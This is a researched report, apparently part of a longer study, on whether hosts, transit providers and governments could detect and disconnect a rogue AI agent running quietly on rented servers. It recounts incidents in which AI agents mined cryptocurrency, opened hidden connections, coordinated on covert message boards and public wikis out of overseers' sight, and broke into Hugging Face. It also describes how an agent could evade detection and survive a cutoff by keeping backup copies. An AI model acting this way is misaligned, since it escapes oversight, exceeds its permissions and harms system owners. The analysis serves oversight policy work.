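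A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, appeals courts had held for more than 50 years that a company could be liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it, and the Supreme Court majority seems to have rejected that standard. Two justices agreed with the result but would have kept a narrower version of the old rule.

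Cox sells internet access to subscribers, not transit to hosts, but a transit provider is even further from the infringement and could make the same argument. If a developer warned a transit provider that a host's tenant was running a stolen model, and later sued the provider under copyright law, the warning alone would not make it liable. The ruling doesn't cover sanctions, criminal law or trade secrets, so a developer's lawyers would probably start with one of those. Providers still have some reason to disconnect persistent copyright infringers. As Ochoa explains, a separate American law protects internet companies, including backbone operators, only if they have a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances.

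### The 2025 guidance for internet providers

Governments can ask providers to act even when the law does not require it. In November 2025, CISA and its partner agencies issued joint advice on bulletproof hosts, which included a recommendation to check new customers' identities.

The agencies mainly advise each provider to compile a list of "high confidence" malicious addresses, ranges and networks from commercial and free threat feeds, add to it by analyzing its own traffic, and use it to filter. They set no numerical threshold for high confidence. In practice, a provider would treat an address as malicious because several reputable feeds list it. The free sources they suggest include Spamhaus's DROP lists, a list of the 1,000 most abusive networks, and ThreatFox, a database of malware infrastructure.

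The agencies are wary of blocking whole networks. A bulletproof host may occupy only a small part of a legitimate network, and it can get a new AS number within two to five business days and move its addresses there. The agencies therefore advise providers to weigh the effect on legitimate traffic each time they decide whether to filter an address, a range or the entire network. They also recommend recording why each filter exists and giving people a way to challenge it.

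The most ambitious proposal is a code of conduct for the whole sector. Providers would block all the malicious ranges in a network for a set time, such as 90 days. They would then ask the network's operator, or its upstream, to confirm that the abusive customers had gone, and would repeat the block if nothing had changed. The agencies want providers to make these terms binding in their contracts and peering agreements.

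Such a code would change several terms in the inequality for ordinary abuse. A provider that disconnected a host under an explicit contract clause would face less risk from a wrongful termination claim, and if it kept the host, other providers might block the host's addresses anyway. But the code would not help with a quiet tenant. Even if the chance of a successful claim fell to zero, keeping the host in the invented example would still cost the provider nothing, while disconnecting it would lose €144,000 in profit.

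In a footnote, the agencies also limit the word "malicious" to cybersecurity threats and risks as American law defines them, which broadly means unauthorised access to computer systems and data, or interference with them. An agent that runs a freely downloadable model and sells translations does neither. One that runs on stolen weights arguably falls within the definition, because somebody had to take the data without permission, but a threat feed would not show that the weights were stolen.

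One stated aim of the guidance is to push criminals towards legitimate hosts, which answer complaints and comply with takedown requests. An AI tenant that causes no visible abuse may already use such a host.

### What a complaint about an AI agent would allege

It is unclear whether any law or hosting contract in force in 2026 names an unsupervised or self-replicating AI agent as a ground for termination. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions the danger of models making copies of themselves, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report certain incidents in which they lose control of a model. But these laws mainly put duties on developers, and neither requires a transit provider to disconnect a host because of what a tenant runs.

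Some hosting companies now address AI in their terms. evroc's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the European cloud company to restrict or suspend a customer's use of an AI service where this is reasonably necessary to comply with the law, particularly the AI Act. The clause therefore helps only if a law already forbids what the customer is doing. evroc also reserves the right to monitor resource use and traffic patterns without notice, which gives it more room to investigate than Hofmann believes he has.

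Without a rule that names such agents, a complainant would have to fit the case into an older category.

| Allegation | Who could make it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on stolen weights | The model's developer | Linking the theft to a particular server |
| The tenant gave a false identity | The host, or the person whose identity it is | The contract is with the host, not the upstream |
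| The agent breaks the model's licence | The model's developer | Many downloadable models have permissive licences |
| No human is in charge of the agent | Anyone who suspects it | Hard to prove, and perhaps not a breach of anything |
| The agent could do serious harm later | A government or safety researcher | No incident has happened yet |

The first allegation is by far the strongest. It involves a specific victim and a crime, and a developer could take it to the police, who could then send aurologic the kind of request it accepts. But it applies only to agents running on stolen weights. If an agent downloaded an open model instead, the complainant would have only the allegations in the last two rows. Those are probably the real reasons for wanting the agent offline, but they fit existing complaint forms worst.

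A host could close part of this gap by adding one sentence to its terms that requires every customer running an autonomous agent to name a person responsible for it. Running an unsupervised agent would then breach the terms from the first day. The host would still have to find out that the named person didn't exist or knew nothing about the agent, but it could do that by asking for a video call, without showing that the agent had harmed anyone.

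The host and its transit provider also face different risks of being sued. An AI agent has no legal personality and can't sue, so a host that correctly identifies one and removes it risks little more than the rent. If the host is mistaken, it has removed a person or company that can sue. The transit provider risks a lawsuit even when the accusation is correct, because its contract is with the host, which can go to court and may have several hundred other customers who lost their connection.

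## Disconnections that did not depend on spam, malware or fraud

Since 2019, network suppliers have disconnected customers over a message board used by mass murderers, a harassment forum, a propaganda campaign and a war. None of these disconnections depended on evidence of spam or malware. An AI tenant that causes no visible abuse produces no such evidence, so these cases are in some ways closer precedents than McColo.

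### How Doppelganger hid its websites

Two Moscow companies, the Social Design Agency and Struktura, run Doppelganger, a campaign that has published forged articles in the style of *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and other newspapers since 2022. Facebook and X block links to the forgeries, so the campaign hides them behind a chain of redirects. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) reconstructs this chain. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that does digital forensics, had monitored the campaign for nine months.

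A fake account posted a link to a throwaway domain, which sent visitors to an intermediary domain. The intermediary sent them on to one of four domains running Keitaro, an ad-tracking program that checked their country. Someone in Germany who clicked on a German link reached the forged article, while someone elsewhere landed on an unrelated website. There were about 50 intermediaries for every 1,000 throwaway domains, and all of them led to the four Keitaro domains, which shared one IP address at Hetzner's data centre in Finland.

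The investigators of McColo had to take malware apart to find the servers that controlled it, whereas Qurium could start from a link that anyone on X could click. The link led to an article that readers could recognize as a forgery without technical knowledge.

More than half of the 1,500 throwaway domains that Qurium analysed in May and June 2024 were on a network named Evil Empire. It belonged to TNSecurity, a London company registered in a teenager's name, and was one of about 20 networks clustered around Aeza. These networks often swapped address blocks and changed names, and one had nine names in less than a year.

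### Who withdrew, and why

Qurium and CORRECTIV published their findings on 11 July 2024. Hetzner had told the reporters that its customer was not under sanctions, but it closed the campaign's accounts after publication. The Record's *Investigation prompts European hosting companies to suspend accounts linked to Russian disinfo* reports that Hostinger, a Lithuanian company, also closed accounts. The Estonian maker of Keitaro revoked the campaign's licences.

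More companies withdrew that autumn, according to *Doppelganger* (Bernhard, Hock and Thust, 2024). In late October the reporters contacted the operator of Kehr, a service that kept social networks from recognising the campaign's links. The operator, a Ukrainian, was horrified and blocked the customer at once. Most of the campaign's links on X stopped working. The reporters then sent 28 web addresses to 1API, a German domain company, which blocked them after what it called a brief review.

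The European Union had sanctioned the two Moscow companies in mid-2023, which barred EU businesses from serving them, even indirectly. The ban had little effect for a year because most of the suppliers said they did not know who their customer was. The reporters connected that customer to the sanctioned companies.

These companies all served the campaign fairly directly. The evidence about transit providers is less clear. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* states that several upstream providers, which it does not name, disconnected the exposed networks because of the investigations. The best-documented case is DataCamp's break with Aeza. Aeza disclosed the break in August 2024, so DataCamp acted within seven weeks.

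DataCamp may have acted over malware as well as propaganda, because the July report described both. Evil Empire's block of 256 addresses had hosted several families of password-stealing programs, and in June the address that served most of its throwaway domains had helped deliver malware hidden in fake Ukrainian invoices. However, DataCamp had kept the contract after security companies linked Aeza and its neighbours to malware. The timing therefore suggests that the propaganda story was decisive, although DataCamp's reasons aren't public.

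According to Qurium, aurologic had done business with Aeza since July 2022, so when Aeza switched to aurologic, it probably moved traffic to an existing connection.

Doppelganger lost much of its reach, at least for a while. It had found a replacement for Kehr by mid-November 2024, but its new links still did not work. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* describes a current version of one of Doppelganger's main sites under a Turkish domain. It also describes how the operation responds when someone takes a site down, by keeping the site's name and changing the ending of its address.

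### The sanctions on Aeza

In April 2025 Russian police arrested two of Aeza's founders over BlackSprut, a large online drug market that had used Aeza's servers, after an undercover officer bought 4.19 grams of mephedrone. One founder had earlier told reporters that BlackSprut was a reseller's customer and that Aeza had ended the reseller's contract because of reports from Spamhaus (Vejnbender). The third owner took over as chief executive. About a dozen of the several hundred address blocks that Aeza's companies announced went back to their original owner, and Qurium saw no sign of other major changes.

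Western governments then imposed sanctions, on different grounds.

| Date | Government and target | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | United States: Aeza Group, three related companies and four executives | Ransomware, password-stealing malware and BlackSprut |
| 19 September 2025 | United Kingdom: Aeza International | Hosting for the Social Design Agency |
| 19 November 2025 | United Kingdom: Aeza Group | Hosting for the Social Design Agency |
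| 19 November 2025 | United States: Hypercore | Acting as a front company for Aeza |

U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* gives the American grounds for sanctioning Aeza and does not mention disinformation. The British grounds, reproduced in *AEZA INTERNATIONAL LTD* by the Latvian business database firmas.lv, say that Aeza made available technology that could help to destabilise Ukraine, with no mention of ransomware. In November, the UK government used its Russia sanctions for Aeza Group and, on the same day, its separate cyber sanctions for Media Land, another Russian host. It therefore treated hosting propaganda as sufficient grounds and did not have to prove that Aeza had helped anyone break into a computer.

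Both governments took action against the same company, but Britain listed it 14 months after Qurium had published much of the relevant evidence, whereas DataCamp had acted within weeks.

Within 24 hours of the American sanctions, Aeza began transferring addresses to Smart Digital Ideas, a Serbian company registered hours after the announcement. By 3 July, Recorded Future had noticed a second new company, Hypercore, in Britain. One of Aeza's address blocks passed to the Serbian company on 3 July and to Hypercore on 4 July. Three days later, the Serbian company obtained its own AS number, sponsored in the address registry by Aeza International. Hypercore had therefore existed for more than four months when the United States listed it (Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025)).

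By September 2026, Aeza International and a related company called NetCrafters were using more than 137,000 addresses, compared with about 6,400 on Aeza's main network in late 2022. These figures come from Qurium's *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, as reported by Antipov (2026) in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*. More than two thirds of the addresses were spread across 11 legal entities. Connectivity suppliers kept serving the infrastructure after it formally passed to other companies.

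The sanctions did not cause all of that growth. Qurium had already counted 47,872 addresses on Aeza International's network in July 2024, so roughly a third of the increase came before any of these sanctions. Antipov also cautions that the count doesn't show that every address serves criminals or that attacks increased. But the sanctions clearly did not disconnect Aeza.

One reason is that the sanctions applied to named companies, while routers carry traffic for blocks of addresses. A transit provider that checks its customers' names against a sanctions list will not recognise a company that is three days old. American rules also cover companies at least half owned by sanctioned parties, but somebody has to find out who the owners are. And a German provider such as aurologic is not bound by American or British sanctions the way a provider in those countries is.

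According to OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, British law requires internet access providers to take reasonable steps to stop users in the UK from reaching content, sites or applications that a designated party provides. This requirement applies to the companies that connect British users, not the upstream providers that connect the host. It is also unclear whether it would cover a tenant's website, since the tenant provides the content and Aeza only rents out the server.

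### 8chan and Kiwi Farms

Two cases involved complaints about hateful websites rather than malware. On 3 August 2019, a gunman killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, after posting a racist manifesto on the message board 8chan. Perpetrators of two other attacks that year had also posted there. Cloudflare, which protects websites from cyberattacks, stopped serving 8chan within two days of the El Paso shooting.

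8chan moved to a similar service, BitMitigate, whose parent company rented servers and connectivity from Voxility. Alex Stamos, a security researcher at Stanford, pointed this out on Twitter on 5 August, and Voxility cut off the equipment that day. This also took down the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site that used the same service. 8chan was mostly offline until November, when it returned as 8kun. The following year, a phone call to a provider in Oregon briefly took 8kun offline again.

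Kiwi Farms is a forum whose users collect personal details about people, many of them transgender, and harass them. In August 2022 the Canadian streamer Clara Sorrenti began a campaign against it after a false report brought armed police to her home. Cloudflare at first defended its policy of serving such sites, then blocked the forum on 3 September, citing an immediate threat to human life. Kiwi Farms found other suppliers, and campaigners complained to them too. In 2023 Hurricane Electric, one of McColo's former upstreams, refused to carry some of the forum's traffic, although the forum was only a customer of one of its customers, and Kiwi Farms returned through other networks.

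The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, condemned Kiwi Farms but objected to Hurricane Electric's action. It argued mainly that transit providers are so few, and so far from the website, that a user they block may have nowhere else to go and no way to appeal. It also expected a provider that blocked one site under pressure to face demands to block others, including from governments that want to silence their critics. EFF wanted the police and courts to pursue the people who had committed crimes on the forum.

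People targeted on Kiwi Farms reasonably answered that the police had not protected them. The police had not stopped McColo either. But EFF's concern about appeals is hard to dismiss, particularly when the evidence is disputed. Anyone could read the threads on Kiwi Farms and judge them. If somebody accused a small translation company of being a rogue AI, a transit provider would have no comparable way to check, and the company might be an ordinary business with unusually few employees.

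### Cogent and Lumen leave Russia

Two large American transit providers withdrew from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Cogent began disconnecting its Russian customers on 4 March, citing sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Its chief executive said he did not want the Russian government using Cogent's network for attacks or propaganda. Lumen followed on 8 March, citing a greater risk of state action against its network.

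Their customers included some of Russia's largest telecommunications companies. Nobody had to prove that any of them had sent spam or hosted malware. But the customers had other upstream providers, and Russia stayed connected to the rest of the internet.

Ukraine's government asked ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, to help revoke Russian domains, and asked RIPE NCC, which assigns internet addresses in Europe, to withdraw Russian networks' addresses. Both refused, arguing that they had to remain neutral and that people needed to communicate during a war.

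The table compares these withdrawals with the other three cases.

| Customer | Who exposed it, and how | Who cut it off | How quickly | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeza, 2024 | Qurium and CORRECTIV traced links to forged news | DataCamp | Within seven weeks | No, Aeza used aurologic |
| 8chan, 2019 | Stamos identified the supplier after a shooting | Voxility | The same day | About three months |
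| Kiwi Farms, 2023 | Campaigners pointed to the forum's own threads | Hurricane Electric | About a year into the campaign | No, it found other routes |
| Russian networks, 2022 | The invasion was public | Cogent and Lumen | 8 and 12 days | Russia stayed online through other upstreams |

### Whether proof of a rogue AI would be enough

A transit cutoff evidently does not require technical abuse. But in all four cases the public could see something to condemn, such as a forged newspaper, a killer's manifesto, threads full of home addresses or an invasion. Aeza also came under government sanctions, but for conduct that investigators had already traced to its customers.

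A quiet AI tenant gives the public nothing similar to look at. Visitors to its website might see only an ordinary translation business. Proof that no human is in charge would have to come from someone such as a developer that had traced its stolen model or an employee of the host, and the public would have to trust whoever presented it. Hofmann of aurologic wanted to hear from the authorities even about a forged article he had traced himself, so he would be unlikely to accept a developer's analysis of a server he couldn't inspect.

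Such a story could still attract wide attention. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 made news around the world, even though it involved agents in a company's own test. If a respected investigator showed that an AI had escaped, rented a server and was paying for it, journalists would probably call the host's upstream providers within hours. Some of those providers might disconnect the host to avoid being known as the company that kept a rogue AI online.

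Whether transit providers would disconnect the host would depend on how frightening the public found the agent. People knew what was wrong with 8chan because 23 people had died. An agent that has only earned money and paid its rent has no victims, and some readers would find the story funny or suspect a publicity stunt. Evidence of what the agent planned to do with the money would make a stronger case for disconnection than evidence that it existed.

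The earlier invented example gives a rough sense of how much pressure this would take. Disconnecting the quiet tenant's host cost the transit provider €264,000, while bad publicity over spammers was expected to cost it €60,000. Publicity about the AI would have to cost more than four times that second figure to justify a cutoff by itself. Much milder publicity might lead the provider to block the agent's single address.

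The speed of past withdrawals is another reason to approach the company closest to the tenant. Kehr and 1API acted soon after a reporter's question because each could recognise the customer and remove it without harming others. An ordinary host could do the same if it learned it was renting a server to a rogue AI.

### What a sanctions designation would need to show

A government could also sanction the host, which would make it unlawful for transit providers in that country to serve it. An agent running on stolen weights fits the conditions of the American order used against Aeza much better than one running on a downloaded model.

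| Condition in the American order | Agent on stolen weights | Agent on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber activity that comes from outside the United States or that someone abroad directs | Yes, if the server is abroad | Yes, if the server is abroad |
| Misappropriation of money, intellectual property, trade secrets or personal data for gain | Yes, the theft of the weights | Probably not |
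| Likely threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy | Plausible for a leading model | Hard to show before an incident |
| Host is responsible for the activity, complicit in it or engaged in it | Only if the host knew or took part | Only if the host knew or took part |

The last condition is a serious obstacle even when the weights are stolen. Aeza had hosted several criminal operations, and the U.S. Treasury accused its technical director of overseeing the installation of BlackSprut on its servers. By contrast, a host with one quiet tenant may know nothing about what that tenant is doing. The order also covers those who give material or technological support to such activity, and this ground might apply to a host that received proof and kept the tenant anyway.

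Britain's standard of proof is lower. Its statement on Aeza Group, quoted in firmas.lv's *Aeza Group LLC*, says only that there are "reasonable grounds to suspect" the company's involvement. Investigators might be able to meet that standard for a rogue AI, even though they could rarely be certain about one. But the suspected conduct must be something the law already lists. Aeza's listing relied on rules about Russia and Ukraine, and the British cyber rules mainly concern unauthorised access to computers or interference with them. An agent that had not broken into any computers would fit neither, so Parliament or ministers would first have to create a new ground for listing.

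A government would also have to decide whom to sanction. American sanctions apply to people and organisations and to their property, and an AI agent is neither a person nor an organisation. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for concealing the source of cryptocurrency that ran partly as programs nobody could alter. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury could not block those programs, because nobody could own them and so they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

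That ruling would not protect an agent's server, which belongs to the host or its supplier. But it suggests that the Treasury would have to designate the host, a front company or a human helper, and prove that party's role. A warning from the Treasury would probably be enough to make an ordinary host remove the agent before any upstream provider had to act, because the host has hundreds of other customers and, unlike Aeza, no practice in moving its business to new companies overnight.

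## How AI agents acting without permission have been noticed so far

A host, a transit provider or a government can act against a rogue agent only after somebody learns it exists. Nobody has reported finding one on servers it had rented. But in 2025 and 2026 several agents took unauthorised actions on other people's systems, and accounts of these incidents often record who noticed, how, and how long it took.

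### ROME and the firewall alerts

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba developed ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency on its developers' processors. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like mining.

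The team at first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern. The researchers then compared the alert times with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code. None of its tasks required mining. The paper doesn't say how long the mining went on before the first alert.

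ROME also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. The paper does not list this connection among the causes of the alerts, so the team may have found it only because they were checking the logs after other traffic triggered alerts.

A managed firewall normally sends alerts to the customer who pays for it. In this case the customer was a research team that wanted to know what was wrong. If an agent rented the servers itself, it would be the customer and would receive the alerts about its own conduct.

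ROME's developers described the episode in a long technical paper they posted on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Outsiders know about it because the developers chose to include it, when they could easily have left it out.

### The break-in and the message board

The Hugging Face incident lets us compare loud and quiet conduct, because OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages for two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May 2026, when an agent left a note on an internal server meant to supply software packages, asking whether any other agent had a certain file. By the next day, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

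Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. The activity continued, and on 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning on OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and found that they were using the board, but the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

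A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it went down. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

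Hugging Face noticed the attack much faster. The agents first ran commands on its servers on 11 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, using a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the agents ran on or whose they were.

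Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored with a third company, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI got in touch again, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Neither company could have identified the attacker as quickly from its own records. OpenAI made its agents' role public on 21 July and first disclosed the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune (2026).

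OpenAI's staff saw the message board more than six weeks before the break-in, but the public learned of the break-in 20 days before it learned of the board. The board had disturbed nobody, and the people who saw it let it continue. The alerts that got responders' attention came from scanning, an outage and odd account activity. OpenAI had a professional security team and complete access to its own machines. A hosting company that found a paying customer doing something odd but harmless would have less reason to intervene.

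### Thirteen thousand edits and thirty edits

In the same months, other OpenAI agents used public websites as message boards. They were allowed to browse the web for their tasks, but not to post messages. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline that independent researchers compiled. On 24 May, agents began posting on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and started removing what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, then stopped.

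*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents stopped soon after people with links to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers took this to mean that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. But the company said nothing publicly until 4 September, when the researchers published their findings and Reuters reported them.

The moderator of the hijacked German wiki was deleting pages in June, but apparently did not know that the spam came from AI agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, which can't be right given those deletions. The researchers discovered the agents' involvement because they went looking after the attack on Hugging Face. They asked a language model what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and checked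 its suggestions.

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a German researcher, then gave their data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours, he was sharing new sites. His group of volunteers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites but could not connect most of the new ones to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

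Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a wiki that a high school teacher had built for a chemistry class. No one seems to have noticed the edits until researchers searched for them in September.

| What the agents did | Who noticed first | How | Time until someone noticed | Time until the public knew |
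|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Suspicious traffic | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's first message board | OpenAI staff | They saw an agent using it | 13 days | 84 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Combined security signals | At most 5 days | 5 days |
| Posts on DseWiki | A moderator | Unwanted edits | 9 days | 103 days |
| Edits on the chemistry wiki | Independent researchers | A search after the DseWiki report | 3 to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |

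The break-in did the most damage and became public soonest, though five cases are too few to show a trend. The 30 edits to the chemistry wiki might never have come to light if the same agents had been less active elsewhere. Those edits were on a public page, and a quiet AI tenant could leave even less evidence.

### The mining agent of October 2026

In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported an AI agent designed to carry out a full cyberattack without human intervention (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). The agent took over models that their owners had left open to the internet and used them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, according to Markovic (2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

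Attackers built this agent, so it had not escaped from anyone. *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий* (Antipov, 2026) says in its headline that one order led to 100,000 actions. Even so, this is the closest of these cases to an agent that makes money on servers outside its developer's control. It was fairly easy to catch because it depended on other people's machines.

Researchers had caught similar operations by running decoys. Between March and May, decoy model servers run by the security company Zenity Labs attracted three operators, two of whom were using automated tools for breaking into systems. An attacker who uses someone else's model also has to send it instructions. Sysdig, another security company, recovered the complete design of one attack tool because the tool sent its full instructions with every request. Neither company would have anything to record from an agent that paid for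 its own server and ran its own model.

An agent like that was still hypothetical when Ortutay wrote about the subject in late September. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described an AI that had moved to outside hardware. It might pay for the service itself, or the bill might go to people who "just don't know that you're there". ROME's mining was a small example of the second case. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considered it "completely unrealistic" that models would spread from server to server, because the leading ones need massive data centres. This objection is weaker for smaller, downloadable models.

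### What is missing from the record

Incident databases have the same gaps as the news coverage they draw on. The OECD's entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), is dated 4 September, the day Reuters published its story. Its AI-generated summary also places the events in spring 2024, two years too early. Counting such entries would mostly measure press coverage of agent misbehavior rather than how often it occurs.

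How much the lack of any reported quiet tenant reveals depends on how easy such tenants are to notice. Suppose that $N$ quiet tenants exist and that each has an independent chance $q$ of being noticed and reported. The chance of seeing no reports at all is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-q)^N$$

If $q$, the chance that any one tenant produces a report, were 50 percent, the chance of no reports from five tenants would be about 3 percent. If $q$ were 1 percent, the chance of no reports from 100 tenants would be 37 percent, and it would take 299 tenants to bring that chance below 5 percent. The recorded incidents can't be used to estimate $q$, because they include only cases that somebody noticed.

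Nearly all of the unauthorised conduct by developers' own agents also involved systems that someone was monitoring, yet the record of it is still incomplete. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on the analysis, but they say their data missed a small fraction of the activity. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log such cases systematically.

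The incidents may also give a misleading picture of how rogue agents behave. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on an impossible task has reasons to try noisy methods, and a tenant with a steady income and its rent paid would not have those reasons.

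### Who would be watching at an abuse-tolerant host

Some of the people who noticed these agents could still have done so if the agents had been running at an abuse-tolerant host. Hugging Face watches its own servers, moderators watch their own wikis, and volunteers search the public web. They can notice an agent that bothers them or posts in public, wherever it runs. They would not notice one that only translated documents for paying customers.

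Staff at OpenAI and the ROME team noticed conduct that had not bothered anyone outside. They could do this because they controlled the machines, had logs of the agents' actions, and wanted the agents to behave. An abuse-tolerant host controls the building and perhaps the machines, but it has no record of the agent's reasoning and makes its money by not questioning its customers. An ordinary host might be more willing to help but would still struggle to tell a rogue agent from a lawful customer.

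An employee or the police could still find the agent by chance, but they would need a reason to examine a disk that appeared to belong to a small translation business.

### What a developer could add

If an agent runs on stolen weights, the model's developer also has a reason to look for it. The developer may have records of when the copy left its network, which account made it and where it went. It also knows how the model tends to behave. Wiedermann-Möller found new traces of OpenAI's agents with only a list of names and phrases, and a developer would have far more material than that.

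A developer's logs could take the place of an abuse complaint, as in this invented example. The logs show that somebody copied a 600 GB file of model weights to an outside address on a Sunday night. Public records tie the address to a hosting company. The developer sends the company the address, the time and the size of the transfer, and asks it to preserve the disk. The police make the same request formally. If the host ignores both, the developer takes the evidence to the host's upstream providers. The evidence has entered the five-step chain at the exposure step, even though nobody has received spam or lost money to a scam.

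The address might belong to an intermediary. OpenAI's agents kept stolen credentials and other files in an account at a third company, so an investigator who followed the data out of OpenAI's network would have reached that company first. The developer would then need that company's records too. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their findings within a day, which shows that tracing can be quick when both sides cooperate, but an abuse-tolerant host would be unlikely to help.

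Suppose the developer has a 60 percent chance of discovering the theft, a 20 percent chance of tracing the copy to its current host, and a 50 percent chance of handing over the evidence. The chance of exposure is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 6 percent. If upstream providers act on half of such cases, the chance of a cutoff is 3 percent. These figures are guesses, but 3 percent is 15 times the 0.2 percent in the earlier example, where the evidence had to begin with visible abuse. Tracing is the least likely step because a copy can move again after the theft.

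It is also uncertain whether the developer would disclose an incident. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection, but Hugging Face had already published its own account. OpenAI kept quiet about the agents on DseWiki, where there was no such victim. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that company officials had known for weeks and that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. It argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents, and promised to publish a framework.

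Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. European law goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of that attack.

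A confidential report from the developer could still be enough to expose a stolen model's host. An authority that received the evidence could send the host or its upstream provider the kind of formal request that aurologic accepts. This would not help with a model that anyone may download.

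## What a cutoff would do to a quiet AI tenant

Suppose a host's only upstream provider finds the evidence convincing and withdraws the host's routes. The effect on a quiet AI tenant depends mainly on the kind of host it uses and whether it has a copy running elsewhere.

### What stops and what keeps running

The tenant's server stays on. If the agent runs its own copy of a model, it can go on planning, writing code and translating documents, because none of that needs the internet. But it can't deliver the translations, collect payment or look for new work. It still holds the key to its cryptocurrency wallet but can't send a transaction. It can't contact other copies of itself either. If it has paid its rent to the end of the month, it can run until then. After that, the host will probably wipe the disk for the next customer.

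An agent that relies on a commercial model is worse off because it also loses access to the model, leaving only a small program on the server waiting for replies.

In one respect, a cutoff could do more damage to an AI agent than it did to McColo's customers. Those customers were people who lived elsewhere, so when the servers in San Jose went offline, they could use another computer to rent new ones. An agent whose only copy is on the disconnected server can't rent a replacement.

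A little preparation would remove this disadvantage. An agent that uses a downloadable model can download the weights again, so it needs to save only its instructions, notes and wallet key, which might take up a few megabytes. It would also need a second copy or a paid helper to restart it. Even a brief reconnection could give the agent enough time to copy the model itself. McColo was back online for several hours through Telia, and a 65 GB model takes about nine minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s.

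### An abuse-tolerant host with noisy neighbours

On an abuse-tolerant host, the agent can lose its connection without anyone knowing that it exists. The spam gang in the earlier invented example had about a 10 percent chance of causing a cutoff in a year. If five such gangs share a host with the agent, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them brings the host down is

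$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^5 \approx 41\%$$

The agent's own conduct adds almost nothing to this figure. The true figure is probably lower, because the same upstream provider judges all five cases, and a provider that ignores the first report may well ignore the others. CyberBunker's upstream providers kept carrying its traffic for six years.

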